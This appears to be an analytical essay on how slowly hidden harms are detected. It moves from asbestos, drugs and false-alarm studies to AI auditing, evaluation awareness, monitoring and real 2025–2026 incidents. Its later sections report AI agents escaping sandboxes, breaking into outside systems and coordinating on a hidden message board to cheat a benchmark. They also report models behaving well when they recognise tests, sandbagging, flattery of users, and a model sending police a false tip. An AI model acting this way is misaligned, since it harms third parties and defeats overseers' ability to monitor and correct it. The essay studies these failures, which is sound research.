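Mesothelioma takes the longest to develop, but doctors traced its cause quickly once they began to look. A South African doctor noticed an unusual number of cases near asbestos mines in 1955, and by 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos was the cause. The link was easier to see because the cancer is normally very rare and doctors already knew asbestos was dangerous. Lung cancer was harder to trace because smoking was making it common, so many victims had another obvious explanation for their illness. Asbestos alone multiplied the risk by about 5, smoking alone by about 10, and the two together by more than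 50. The British government did not compensate workers for lung cancer until 30 years after the 1955 study, and then only if they also had asbestosis.

Long delays also give an industry a ready defence, through what Gee and Greenberg call the "latency lacuna". Suppose factories reduce dust every decade and cancer takes 20 years to appear. A study in 1955 can measure only the effect of dust from 1935, so the owners can say that conditions are much better now. In 1975 they can say the same about a study of the effect of dust from 1955, because conditions have improved again. A doctor told a British government inquiry in 1906 that factories were now taking more care over dust, and people were still offering the same reassurance decades later.

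Healthy survivors also made asbestos seem safer than it was. When Gee visited British asbestos factories in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, workers pointed to retired colleagues who still came to the annual pensioners' party in good health, which left out those who had died. The 1930 study similarly examined only current employees, so it missed those who had left because of illness.

Slow detection explains only part of the asbestos disaster. For much of the century before Britain banned all asbestos in 1998–99, the harm was visible to people without the power to stop it, and those with the power had reasons to ignore it. In 1898, 19 years after large-scale mining began in Canada, the factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers. A doctor who spoke to a 1906 inquiry had been told by a patient that he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom,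 and nobody checked the patient's claim. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931, but they covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions in the next 37 years.

By then, most of the harm could not be undone. Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the European Union over the following decades. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when experts had accepted the evidence on mesothelioma, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected in the country by 2030.

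### Late lessons and false alarms

Gee and Greenberg's history is a chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), which covers 14 hazards, including radiation and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The report's preface gives the opposite account to FDAReview's, describing the costs of prevention as usually tangible, clearly allocated and often short-term, and the costs of inaction as less tangible and longer-term.

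Both accounts fit their own examples. A factory owner who has to install ventilation gets a bill and can complain to the government, but a patient who never hears of a drug doesn't know there is anything to complain about. So the harm from a restriction is easy to see when it falls on an existing business, and hard to see when the restriction prevents a product that few people know about.

The 2001 cases can't show how often early warnings are right, because they were all warnings that governments should have heeded. The editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases that other writers had called false alarms in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume in 2013. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later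 evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist.

Hansen and Tickner judged only four of the 88 cases to be real false alarms. They judged about a third to be real risks and another third to be undecided, and most of the rest had led to no regulation or involved a trade-off with some other risk. They conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

That conclusion is too strong. *Regulatory False Positives* (Cox, 2007) argued that the original version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007), labelled highly uncertain risks as real, for instance by treating disputed statistical associations as proven causes. The review's definition of a false positive also covers much less than overregulation. A rule against a real risk can still do more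 harm than good, and a list of famous scares won't include products that nobody developed. And two of the four false alarms were not restrictions. In one, the US government planned to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and in the other it encouraged farmers to plant extra maize.

The undecided cases may include false alarms that no one has discovered because feedback is one-sided. Suppose ten users of a new solvent develop a rare illness and the government bans the solvent. If the ten cases were a coincidence, watching the next thousand users would have been the best way to find out, but the ban prevents this. The solvent may then remain undecided indefinitely, and Hansen and Tickner's method would not count it as a false alarm.

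Two of the four cases were genuine restrictions, and they suggest that this problem is sometimes avoidable. In 1977, the US government required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. People could still buy it, and scientists eventually concluded that the mechanism in rats appeared irrelevant to humans. In 1968, the FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It approved no further uses of irradiation for many years, but laboratory work continued. A 1981 World Health Organization review found irradiated food safe, and the FDA allowed irradiated spices in 1983. Hansen and Tickner count saccharin and irradiated food among the most tested hazards ever.

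The question about irradiated food concerned toxicity, so animal experiments could answer it. Even so, the correction took 15 years, which hardly supports the remark that over-regulation "can be quickly caught". The swine flu programme fits that remark better. Officials suspended vaccination in December 1976, within months of starting it, after reports linked the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare form of paralysis. The injury was rare and distinctive, which again made the harm easier to trace. By the end of the winter, it was also obvious that the epidemic had not appeared.

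An approval requirement differs from a ban because it gives companies a reason to collect evidence. Lietzan (2019), in *Access Before Evidence and the Price of the FDA's New Drug Authorities*, points out that thousands of prescription drugs are on sale in America without FDA approval, many of them for half a century or longer. Decades of use have not produced the evidence of safety and effectiveness that approval requires. When a company finally runs the trials, it does so for a temporary monopoly. Lietzan also warns that if the requirements are too demanding, companies may invest in something else. So a restriction can sometimes lead companies to collect good evidence that they might not collect if they could sell freely.

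### How far the comparison with AI goes

The drug cases are most useful for thinking about AI harms that resemble ordinary misfortunes. If a therapy chatbot doubled the rate at which patients relapsed into depression, their doctors, like those who prescribed Vioxx, would probably not detect the harm without a controlled trial. If the chatbot instead gave hundreds of users the same bizarre delusion, psychiatrists might notice within weeks. Losses from restriction probably also vary in how easy they are to notice. Programmers who lose a tool they use every day will protest, as Italians did, but patients who have never heard of a blocked diagnostic system will not.

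The latency lacuna may be worse for AI than for asbestos. Developers replace their models within months, so a five-year study of a companion chatbot would describe a system hardly anyone still used. The company could say the new version was safer, and researchers would need another five years to check. Like drug companies, AI companies decide which products to build and where to release them. Carpenter and Ting could count abandoned drugs because American regulators track drugs from an early stage, but no comparable register of abandoned AI products exists.

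In other respects AI is easier to monitor. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can record conversations, compare users of two versions and withdraw a faulty one the same day. Nobody could have done that with asbestos, which stays in buildings for decades. A downloaded model is more like asbestos, because its developer cannot easily track its use or withdraw it.

The comparison fails where AI could do harm on a much larger scale than any drug. A dangerous drug mostly injures the people who take it and sometimes their children, and regulators elsewhere can learn from those injuries in time to protect everyone else. A powerful AI system could injure people who never used it, even in countries that had banned it. Drugs also act the same way in trials as in ordinary use, so a well-run trial is a fair guide to their effects. Some AI models can tell a test from real use, as Bengio and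 colleagues reported, and a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass a trial and still be harmful in ordinary use.

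## Tests of whether hidden faults in AI systems can be found

Suppose a company gives an AI model a fake email account to test whether the model will blackmail a fictional executive. If the model behaves well only because it has detected that the account is fake, the result does not reliably show what it would do with a real one.

### Why a fault might stay hidden

An AI system's ability to recognise that it is being tested is called *evaluation awareness*. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists among the limitations of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

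A model may also have a dangerous tendency but lack the ability to act on it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined an AI that cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down, and turns on them once it is strong enough to win. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, accepts that a model might in principle do something similar, deciding that it can't risk getting caught and doing nothing visibly wrong for many months after release. Even without such a strategy, a model that takes reckless shortcuts will do little damage if it can only draft emails, but a great deal if it can run a company's computer network.

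Some harm might involve no faulty model. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions will have less reason to look after people's interests, and people could lose influence through thousands of decisions that each look sensible. Testing one model would not reveal this, and there might never be an accident to investigate.

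Even visible signs may not move people to act, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The essay describes an experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent of the time. A fire alarm helps because it lets people leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky expected no equivalent signal for AI, so that people would fail to act until it was "too late to help much, in the best case". MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* quoted this passage.

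If any of these arguments is right, we should expect a period in which nothing seems badly wrong. We would see the same thing if AI were safe, so we can't tell from it who is right. Researchers can learn more by creating a fault themselves and counting how often other people find it.

### Planting a fault and searching for it

Nobody knows how many faults an ordinary audit has missed, just as a court doesn't know how many of the people it detained would have committed no crime. Researchers can test auditors by planting a fault and checking whether the auditors find it.

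In the newest large test of this kind, *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 faults, such as inventing citations or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit the fault when asked. Another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version and then made ten guesses about its fault. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. The auditor ran 16 audits of each version with each set of tools.

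The auditor found the fault in 35.5 per cent of audits when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent when it had the best of the extra tools, a helper model that wrote many varied prompts. If a regulator thought there was a 30 per cent chance that a model had a dangerous fault, and an auditor with a 58 per cent success rate found nothing, the chance would fall only to about 15 per cent.

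These averages hide large differences between faults. Using chat alone, the auditor found a planted fault concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave it records from Petri, an automated tool that puts a model through simulated situations, it found the deference in 41 audits and the animal-welfare fault in 37. A company that repeats one kind of audit may therefore keep missing the same faults.

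Success also depended on how the model had acquired its fault. With the best tool, about 85 per cent of audits succeeded when the model had learned the fault from documents describing it. The overall figures imply a success rate of only about 31 per cent when it had learned from examples of the behaviour. Accidental faults seem more likely to resemble the second group, because a company is unlikely to train a model on descriptions of a fault it doesn't know about.

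In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers during training. Four teams looked for the problem without knowing what it was. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only chat with the model, did not. But the model had also learned from documents describing the relevant behaviour, so the teams may have had an easier task than auditors of a real model would.

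*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether auditors could detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. One team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and a second team couldn't reliably tell which ones did. The second team did find that a little further training on a single correct example of the task consistently restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved the other models too, so treating every improvement as proof of sandbagging would raise false alarms. A developer could still use the training to recover hidden abilities without knowing which models were sandbagging.

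| Test | Auditors and models | Access | Faults found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One AI auditor, 56 models | Chat alone | 35.5% of audits | Unknown, as every model had a fault |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | One AI auditor, 56 models | Chat and the best extra tool | 58.0% of audits | Unknown, for the same reason |
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams, one model | Internals and training data for three teams, chat for one | Three teams of four | Unknown, as the only model had a fault |
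| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | One team, five models | Chat, internals and further training | No reliable detection | Some honest models also improved with training |

The missing false-alarm rates matter for policy. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a dangerous fault, and that an auditor catches 58 per cent of these but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones. The auditor will flag about three dangerous models and nearly ten sound ones. A regulator who blocked every flagged model would be wrong about three times in four, though this might still be worthwhile if the three dangerous models could do enough damage. In AuditBench, an audit could succeed despite nine wrong guesses, but a real auditor would have to work out which guess to believe.

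The auditor sometimes failed even when it had useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it neglected some tools, mistook noise for a signal, or saw a real clue without working out what it meant. Better tools for producing evidence therefore didn't always improve the audits.

Real audits could go better than these tests. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger auditor might recognise more of the clues. Anthropic also reported in April that it had deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and that small changes to its normal training didn't readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. The hardest kinds of planted fault may therefore be rarer in practice than in a benchmark. But Anthropic ran those experiments on much weaker models than Mythos Preview, and said this significantly limited its confidence that the finding would carry over. AuditBench's models were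 not state of the art either, and a stronger model might be better at concealing a fault.

### Whether models recognise tests

Planted-fault tests don't measure how often real models notice that they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell records of tests from records of real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

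Newer work suggests that such scores are less reliable than they look. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in September, measures evaluation awareness in AI models. It confirms that leading models can often recognise a test. But about 11 per cent of the variation in scores came from which AI model had produced the examples of real use, and changing this could alter the ranking of the models being tested. A way of asking the question that worked very well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance. So when a model appears unable to recognise tests, the researchers may have asked it badly.

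A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, but if it behaves better, testers are much more likely to miss a fault. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks of some kind. If it can't tell the tests from real tasks, the chance that fifty tests show no misbehaviour is about 0.5 per cent. If it recognises four tests in five and behaves well in those, it will misbehave in only 2 per cent of tests, and the chance that all fifty show no misbehaviour rises to 36 per cent.

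Researchers can't easily tell whether this is happening. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, Anthropic built simulations of the worst case and ran other models through them. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about what the newer models would do in the real world, because in a simulated copy of the original incident they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

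AISI, whose own tests had also led to an incident with Mythos 5, looked into the same question. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. Both are expert organisations with privileged access, but they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested.

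Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that evaluation awareness undermines tests much more if a model is dangerously misaligned. Unlike a well-meaning model, such a model has a reason to behave differently when it recognizes a test. If this is right, researchers could find that test recognition makes little difference to how most models behave and still be badly wrong about a dangerous one.

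### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The most capable were Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger model for internal use. The first of the report's eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight methods. If that is right, Anthropic would probably have noticed a severe and widespread fault. Since it had noticed none, it judged that such a fault was very unlikely.

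The reasoning is sensible, but most of it depends on the first claim, that the models lack strong covert capabilities. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one were false. Much of the evidence for it comes from tests, and a model with such capabilities might be able to recognise the tests and manipulate the results.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already raised this kind of objection when it reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might be weakening the company's assessment (METR, 2026). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR and published on 20 October, then examined the August argument.

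Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

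Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A legislator who relied on the published report would have been more reassured about the monitoring than METR was.

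METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic matters more than the agreement. Suppose one model is trustworthy and another would copy itself to outside computers if it could. If neither is able to, both will have a perfect record of never escaping. The records are accurate, and the company is safe for now, but it can't use them to tell which model is trustworthy. If the next model is able to escape, its predecessors' years of good behaviour will provide almost no evidence about whether it will try. A record produced by tested safeguards would be a better guide, as long as the safeguards still worked on the stronger model.

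Anthropic has a good reply to this. A model probably wouldn't go straight from being unable to deceive anyone to deceiving everyone. At some stage it would be able to attempt deception but not do it well, and its failed attempts would warn people. In its April update, Anthropic argued that its models up to Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to have been concealing dangerous aims, because there had been no such failures.

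How much this helps depends on the size of the steps between models. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, one is likely to pass through the clumsy stage while people are watching, but a large jump might skip that stage. The update acknowledges that Mythos Preview was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than previous models had been over their predecessors, and gives the record of earlier models less weight for that reason. The August report also lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.

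It can also be hard to tell whether a warning has occurred. On 5 November METR published a review of a different part of the August report, about the risk that AI will greatly speed up AI research. This time it had extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which is meant to give notice that more safeguards will soon be necessary. Almost four months after the date in question, it was still unclear whether the models had crossed that threshold.

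Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers move faster, which is fair. But METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently, and a regulator who sees only METR's conclusions has to trust its judgement.

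### Copying, rerunning and looking inside

Researchers can copy an AI model, restart it at any point in a recorded task, change one detail and see what it does differently. They can repeat this a thousand times, and they can also examine the model's internal activity. Investigators of earlier hazards could not test counterfactuals this directly. Doctors, for example, couldn't take a Vioxx patient back to the day before a heart attack and withhold the pill. This difference is a strong reason to expect people to find faults in AI sooner than they found the dangers of asbestos.

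The incidents with Claude tested whether hidden faults can be found. In one, an internal research model broke into other organisations' systems during an exercise, realised that they were real, and stopped. The record alone suggests that the model was reckless but had a conscience. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that record, it continued the attack in most cases. It may have stopped the first time only by luck, which nobody could have discovered from a single incident.

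Rerunning also corrected Anthropic's early explanation. Anthropic at first reported that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated in its written reasoning. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, Mythos 5 became more willing to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its written reasoning. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, did become significantly less likely to attack when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

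Looking inside the models revealed less. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5's internal activity only weakly suggested that its statements didn't match its internal state. In AuditBench, tools for examining or altering a model's internals raised the auditor's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, and hardly at all on harder ones. One such tool, meant to push the model towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate from 35.5 to 22.3 per cent. The best tools worked entirely from outside, by prompting the model in varied ways. Inspection of internals may improve, but it is still far from reliably revealing bad intentions.

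Rerunning a record is powerful once somebody knows which one to choose and what to change. It helps less in finding an unknown fault, because someone first has to think of a situation that brings it out. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe inventing situations in which a failure could plausibly do harm, simulating them, and running models through them. Before the incidents, nobody at the company had tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

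Automatic monitoring can cover situations that nobody thought to test, since a computer can read far more records than any team of people. Anthropic checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught them reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident, which involved Mythos 5, but caught the others. It missed that incident because, based on the model's reasoning, it classified the surroundings as simulated and the actions as harmless.

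Some faults also depend on people, whom researchers can't copy. Researchers can rerun a therapy chatbot's side of a conversation as often as they like, but not the year a depressed user spent talking to it, so they would need a controlled trial, as with Vioxx. The slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be even harder to test for, because it would involve whole economies and governments, and there is no second society to use as a control group.

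## What AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 show about detection

Sheshadri and colleagues planted a fault in every model that their auditor examined. When an AI system fails in ordinary use, or during a test of something else, nobody expects it. The dates of real incidents are therefore a better guide to how long a fault can go unnoticed.

The table lists five incidents whose dates are public. In three of them, *agents* (AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into real organisations' computers during tests of the agents' hacking ability.

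| Incident | Began | Noticed | By whom | Became public | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT flatters its users | 25 April 2025 | Within two days | Users | 27 April 2025 | OpenAI restored the previous version and said such behaviour could block future releases |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | August 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting records for METR | 9 September 2026 | Anthropic searched 481 million records for similar cases |
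| Three other Claude models break into outside systems | April 2026 onwards | 24 July 2026 | Anthropic, in a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic halted its hacking tests and later added a monitor that blocks escapes |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 12 May 2026 (first messages); 11 July (break-in) | Late May (messages); by 16 July (break-in) | An OpenAI team; then Hugging Face | 16 July 2026 (attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | OpenAI extended its monitoring to internal tests and paused some training |
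| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October 2026 | Anthropic | 9 October 2026 | Anthropic cut off live internet access for its internal tests |

### Flattery that users noticed in a weekend

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised almost anything users wrote, and they posted examples online. By Sunday the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly acknowledged the problem, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

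OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's checks. The update did well on the standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

Millions of people could see the flattery and remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, so users caught in two days what OpenAI had missed. If the flattery had increased a little each month, they might never have complained all at once, since the people in the advance trial had liked it. Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor, when it could only chat with the model, also usually missed the model's tendency to defer to users.

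### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, to look for material about a test they were taking. The test, ExploitGym, requires a model to exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left one another messages on a shared internal service and found a way onto the internet.

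According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message, asking others for a missing file, on 12 May during an earlier training run. About two weeks later, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the alarm to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.

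A week later the agents overloaded the shared service and crashed it. Engineers rebuilt the service, which happened to wipe the message board, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board, and by 11 July they were taking confidential data from Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI staff had therefore seen a sign within about two weeks and traced it to its source by late June. But the finding did not reach anyone who both understood it and could stop the tests. The managers who dealt with the crash in July did not know about the message board.

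Hugging Face noticed the break-in much faster. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the agents took more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend, so the attack was not very stealthy. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and had already begun containing it when OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and connecting the activity to Hugging Face took another day.

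OpenAI's first public statement said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the 19 July alert, but the statement alone made detection seem more successful than it was. The August account added the late May sighting and acknowledged that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, sent three people to investigate at OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept the stolen answers. This was pointless, because OpenAI's version did not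 make the check they were worried about.

The investigation also showed how hard it can be to establish what happened even after an incident is known. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* says that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that 7 per cent of the records METR examined were fake. Because there was so much to read, the investigators relied heavily on OpenAI's own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. One AI analysis misleadingly played down plainly malicious behaviour, though METR had no specific evidence that this was deliberate. The investigators also could not question the model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

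Of the five incidents, this one is the best candidate for an underregulation error, because a rule requiring developers to monitor their internal tests would probably have helped. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Complying with the rule would have taken some computing power and staff time.

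The estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and in June the on-call team let the test continue.

### Whether it was a warning shot

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. A *warning shot* is a limited, visible failure that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. The break-in fits this description fairly well. Hugging Face says it found no evidence of tampering with its public models or data, though SecureWorld notes that this finding comes from the company's own investigation. The incident also showed that agents could work together to escape their controls and would do so even for a test score.

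People also acted on the warning. OpenAI paused some of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and began requiring monitors whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. California later sued the company. When a leading developer announces that its own agents have attacked another company, its competitors are unlikely to look foolish for checking theirs. Yudkowsky had worried that no signal about AI would let people react without looking foolish.

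Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and by the next day had found break-ins involving three of its models. The earliest break-in dated from April. Agents that were supposed to be offline had internet access because Anthropic and the partner that built the tests had misunderstood each other.

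None of the three organisations had raised the alarm, and the two that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed anything. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public library for programmers, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The library's automatic defences removed the software after about an hour, which limited the damage. But nobody discovered the fault in the model or the mistake in the test until Anthropic went looking.

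The next danger may differ from the one that gave the warning. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans on a shared message board and crashed the service they were using. METR found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to hide from people, and they apparently meant their fake records to fool the scoring system. Learning to catch agents like these may not help much in catching one that works alone, slowly and in secret.

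Suppose a company's agents develop 40 serious faults in a year, 20 noisy and 20 quiet, and its monitors catch 19 of the noisy ones and two of the quiet ones. About nine in ten of the faults it catches will be noisy. If engineers improve the monitors by studying those faults, the monitors will get even better at catching noisy ones, and next year's results will seem to confirm that nearly all faults are noisy.

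### A false tip in the spam folder

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes less dramatic failures. Claude had run commands on other people's servers, worked around restrictions on data and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

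In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions forbade it to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not mention forms.

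Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in their records, filed as spam. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The spam filter prevented any harm, but it also made the police less likely to notice the tip. A more convincing tip could have sent a detective looking for a witness who did not exist. The detective would probably have blamed a human hoaxer, so the harm would have been greater but no easier to trace to Anthropic.

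Anthropic's earlier searches were little help here. On 9 September, four weeks before it told the police, Anthropic published the results of its search through 481 million records. The first stage looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known break-ins and nothing else as serious. That result did not rule out much less serious incidents, such as a false tip.

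### Jobs that nobody advertised

In all five incidents, somebody could go back and read what the AI had written. Harm spread across a labour market leaves no such record. Suppose a company that used to hire ten junior programmers a year now hires eight, because AI does some of the work. It has dismissed nobody, and the two people it would have hired don't know those jobs would have existed.

Permitting a technology, like restricting one, can prevent things from happening. The people who lose out when a technology is permitted, like Bastiat's shoemaker, have as little reason to complain about the policy as those who lose out when one is restricted.

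In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records to estimate a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. This first estimate came almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. A year later, their *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) found that employment in this group was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

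A Statistics Canada study reported in November 2026 found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Young people were finding it harder to get hired even in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else, such as a weak economy, caused at least part of the decline.

The two studies could both be right, since they cover different countries and one measures employment while the other measures hiring. Comparing groups of workers can also exaggerate a loss. If 100 young people work in exposed jobs and 100 in other jobs, and AI leads ten of them to become waiters instead of programmers, the numbers become 90 and 110. Employment in exposed jobs is then 18 per cent lower than in the others. Everyone still has a job, though the ten waiters may well be worse off.

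Four years after ChatGPT's release, researchers still haven't settled how much work young people have lost to AI. Economists took about as long to produce a disputed estimate of the apps lost to Europe's privacy law. Even a solid estimate of the lost work would not prove that governments had regulated too little until someone named a better policy, perhaps a subsidy for hiring young workers.

### What a list of incidents leaves out

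The table includes only incidents that people have already discovered. This makes detection look faster than it is, because the slowest discoveries haven't happened yet. Suppose one incident begins every month, and half are discovered after one month and the other half after two years. At the end of the first year, people will know of about six incidents, all discovered after one month, but the true average lag is just over a year.

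Anthropic's record has already changed in this way. In July, the oldest break-in Anthropic knew of had gone unnoticed for about three months. A few weeks later it found the January break-in, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The first search had missed the records of it because Anthropic had not realised the agent had internet access.

The number of known incidents also depends on which developers look for them. Anthropic found its first three by reviewing 141,006 test runs. A developer that didn't review its runs would have missed such incidents, and its record would look better. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents, but developers can report only the ones they have found.

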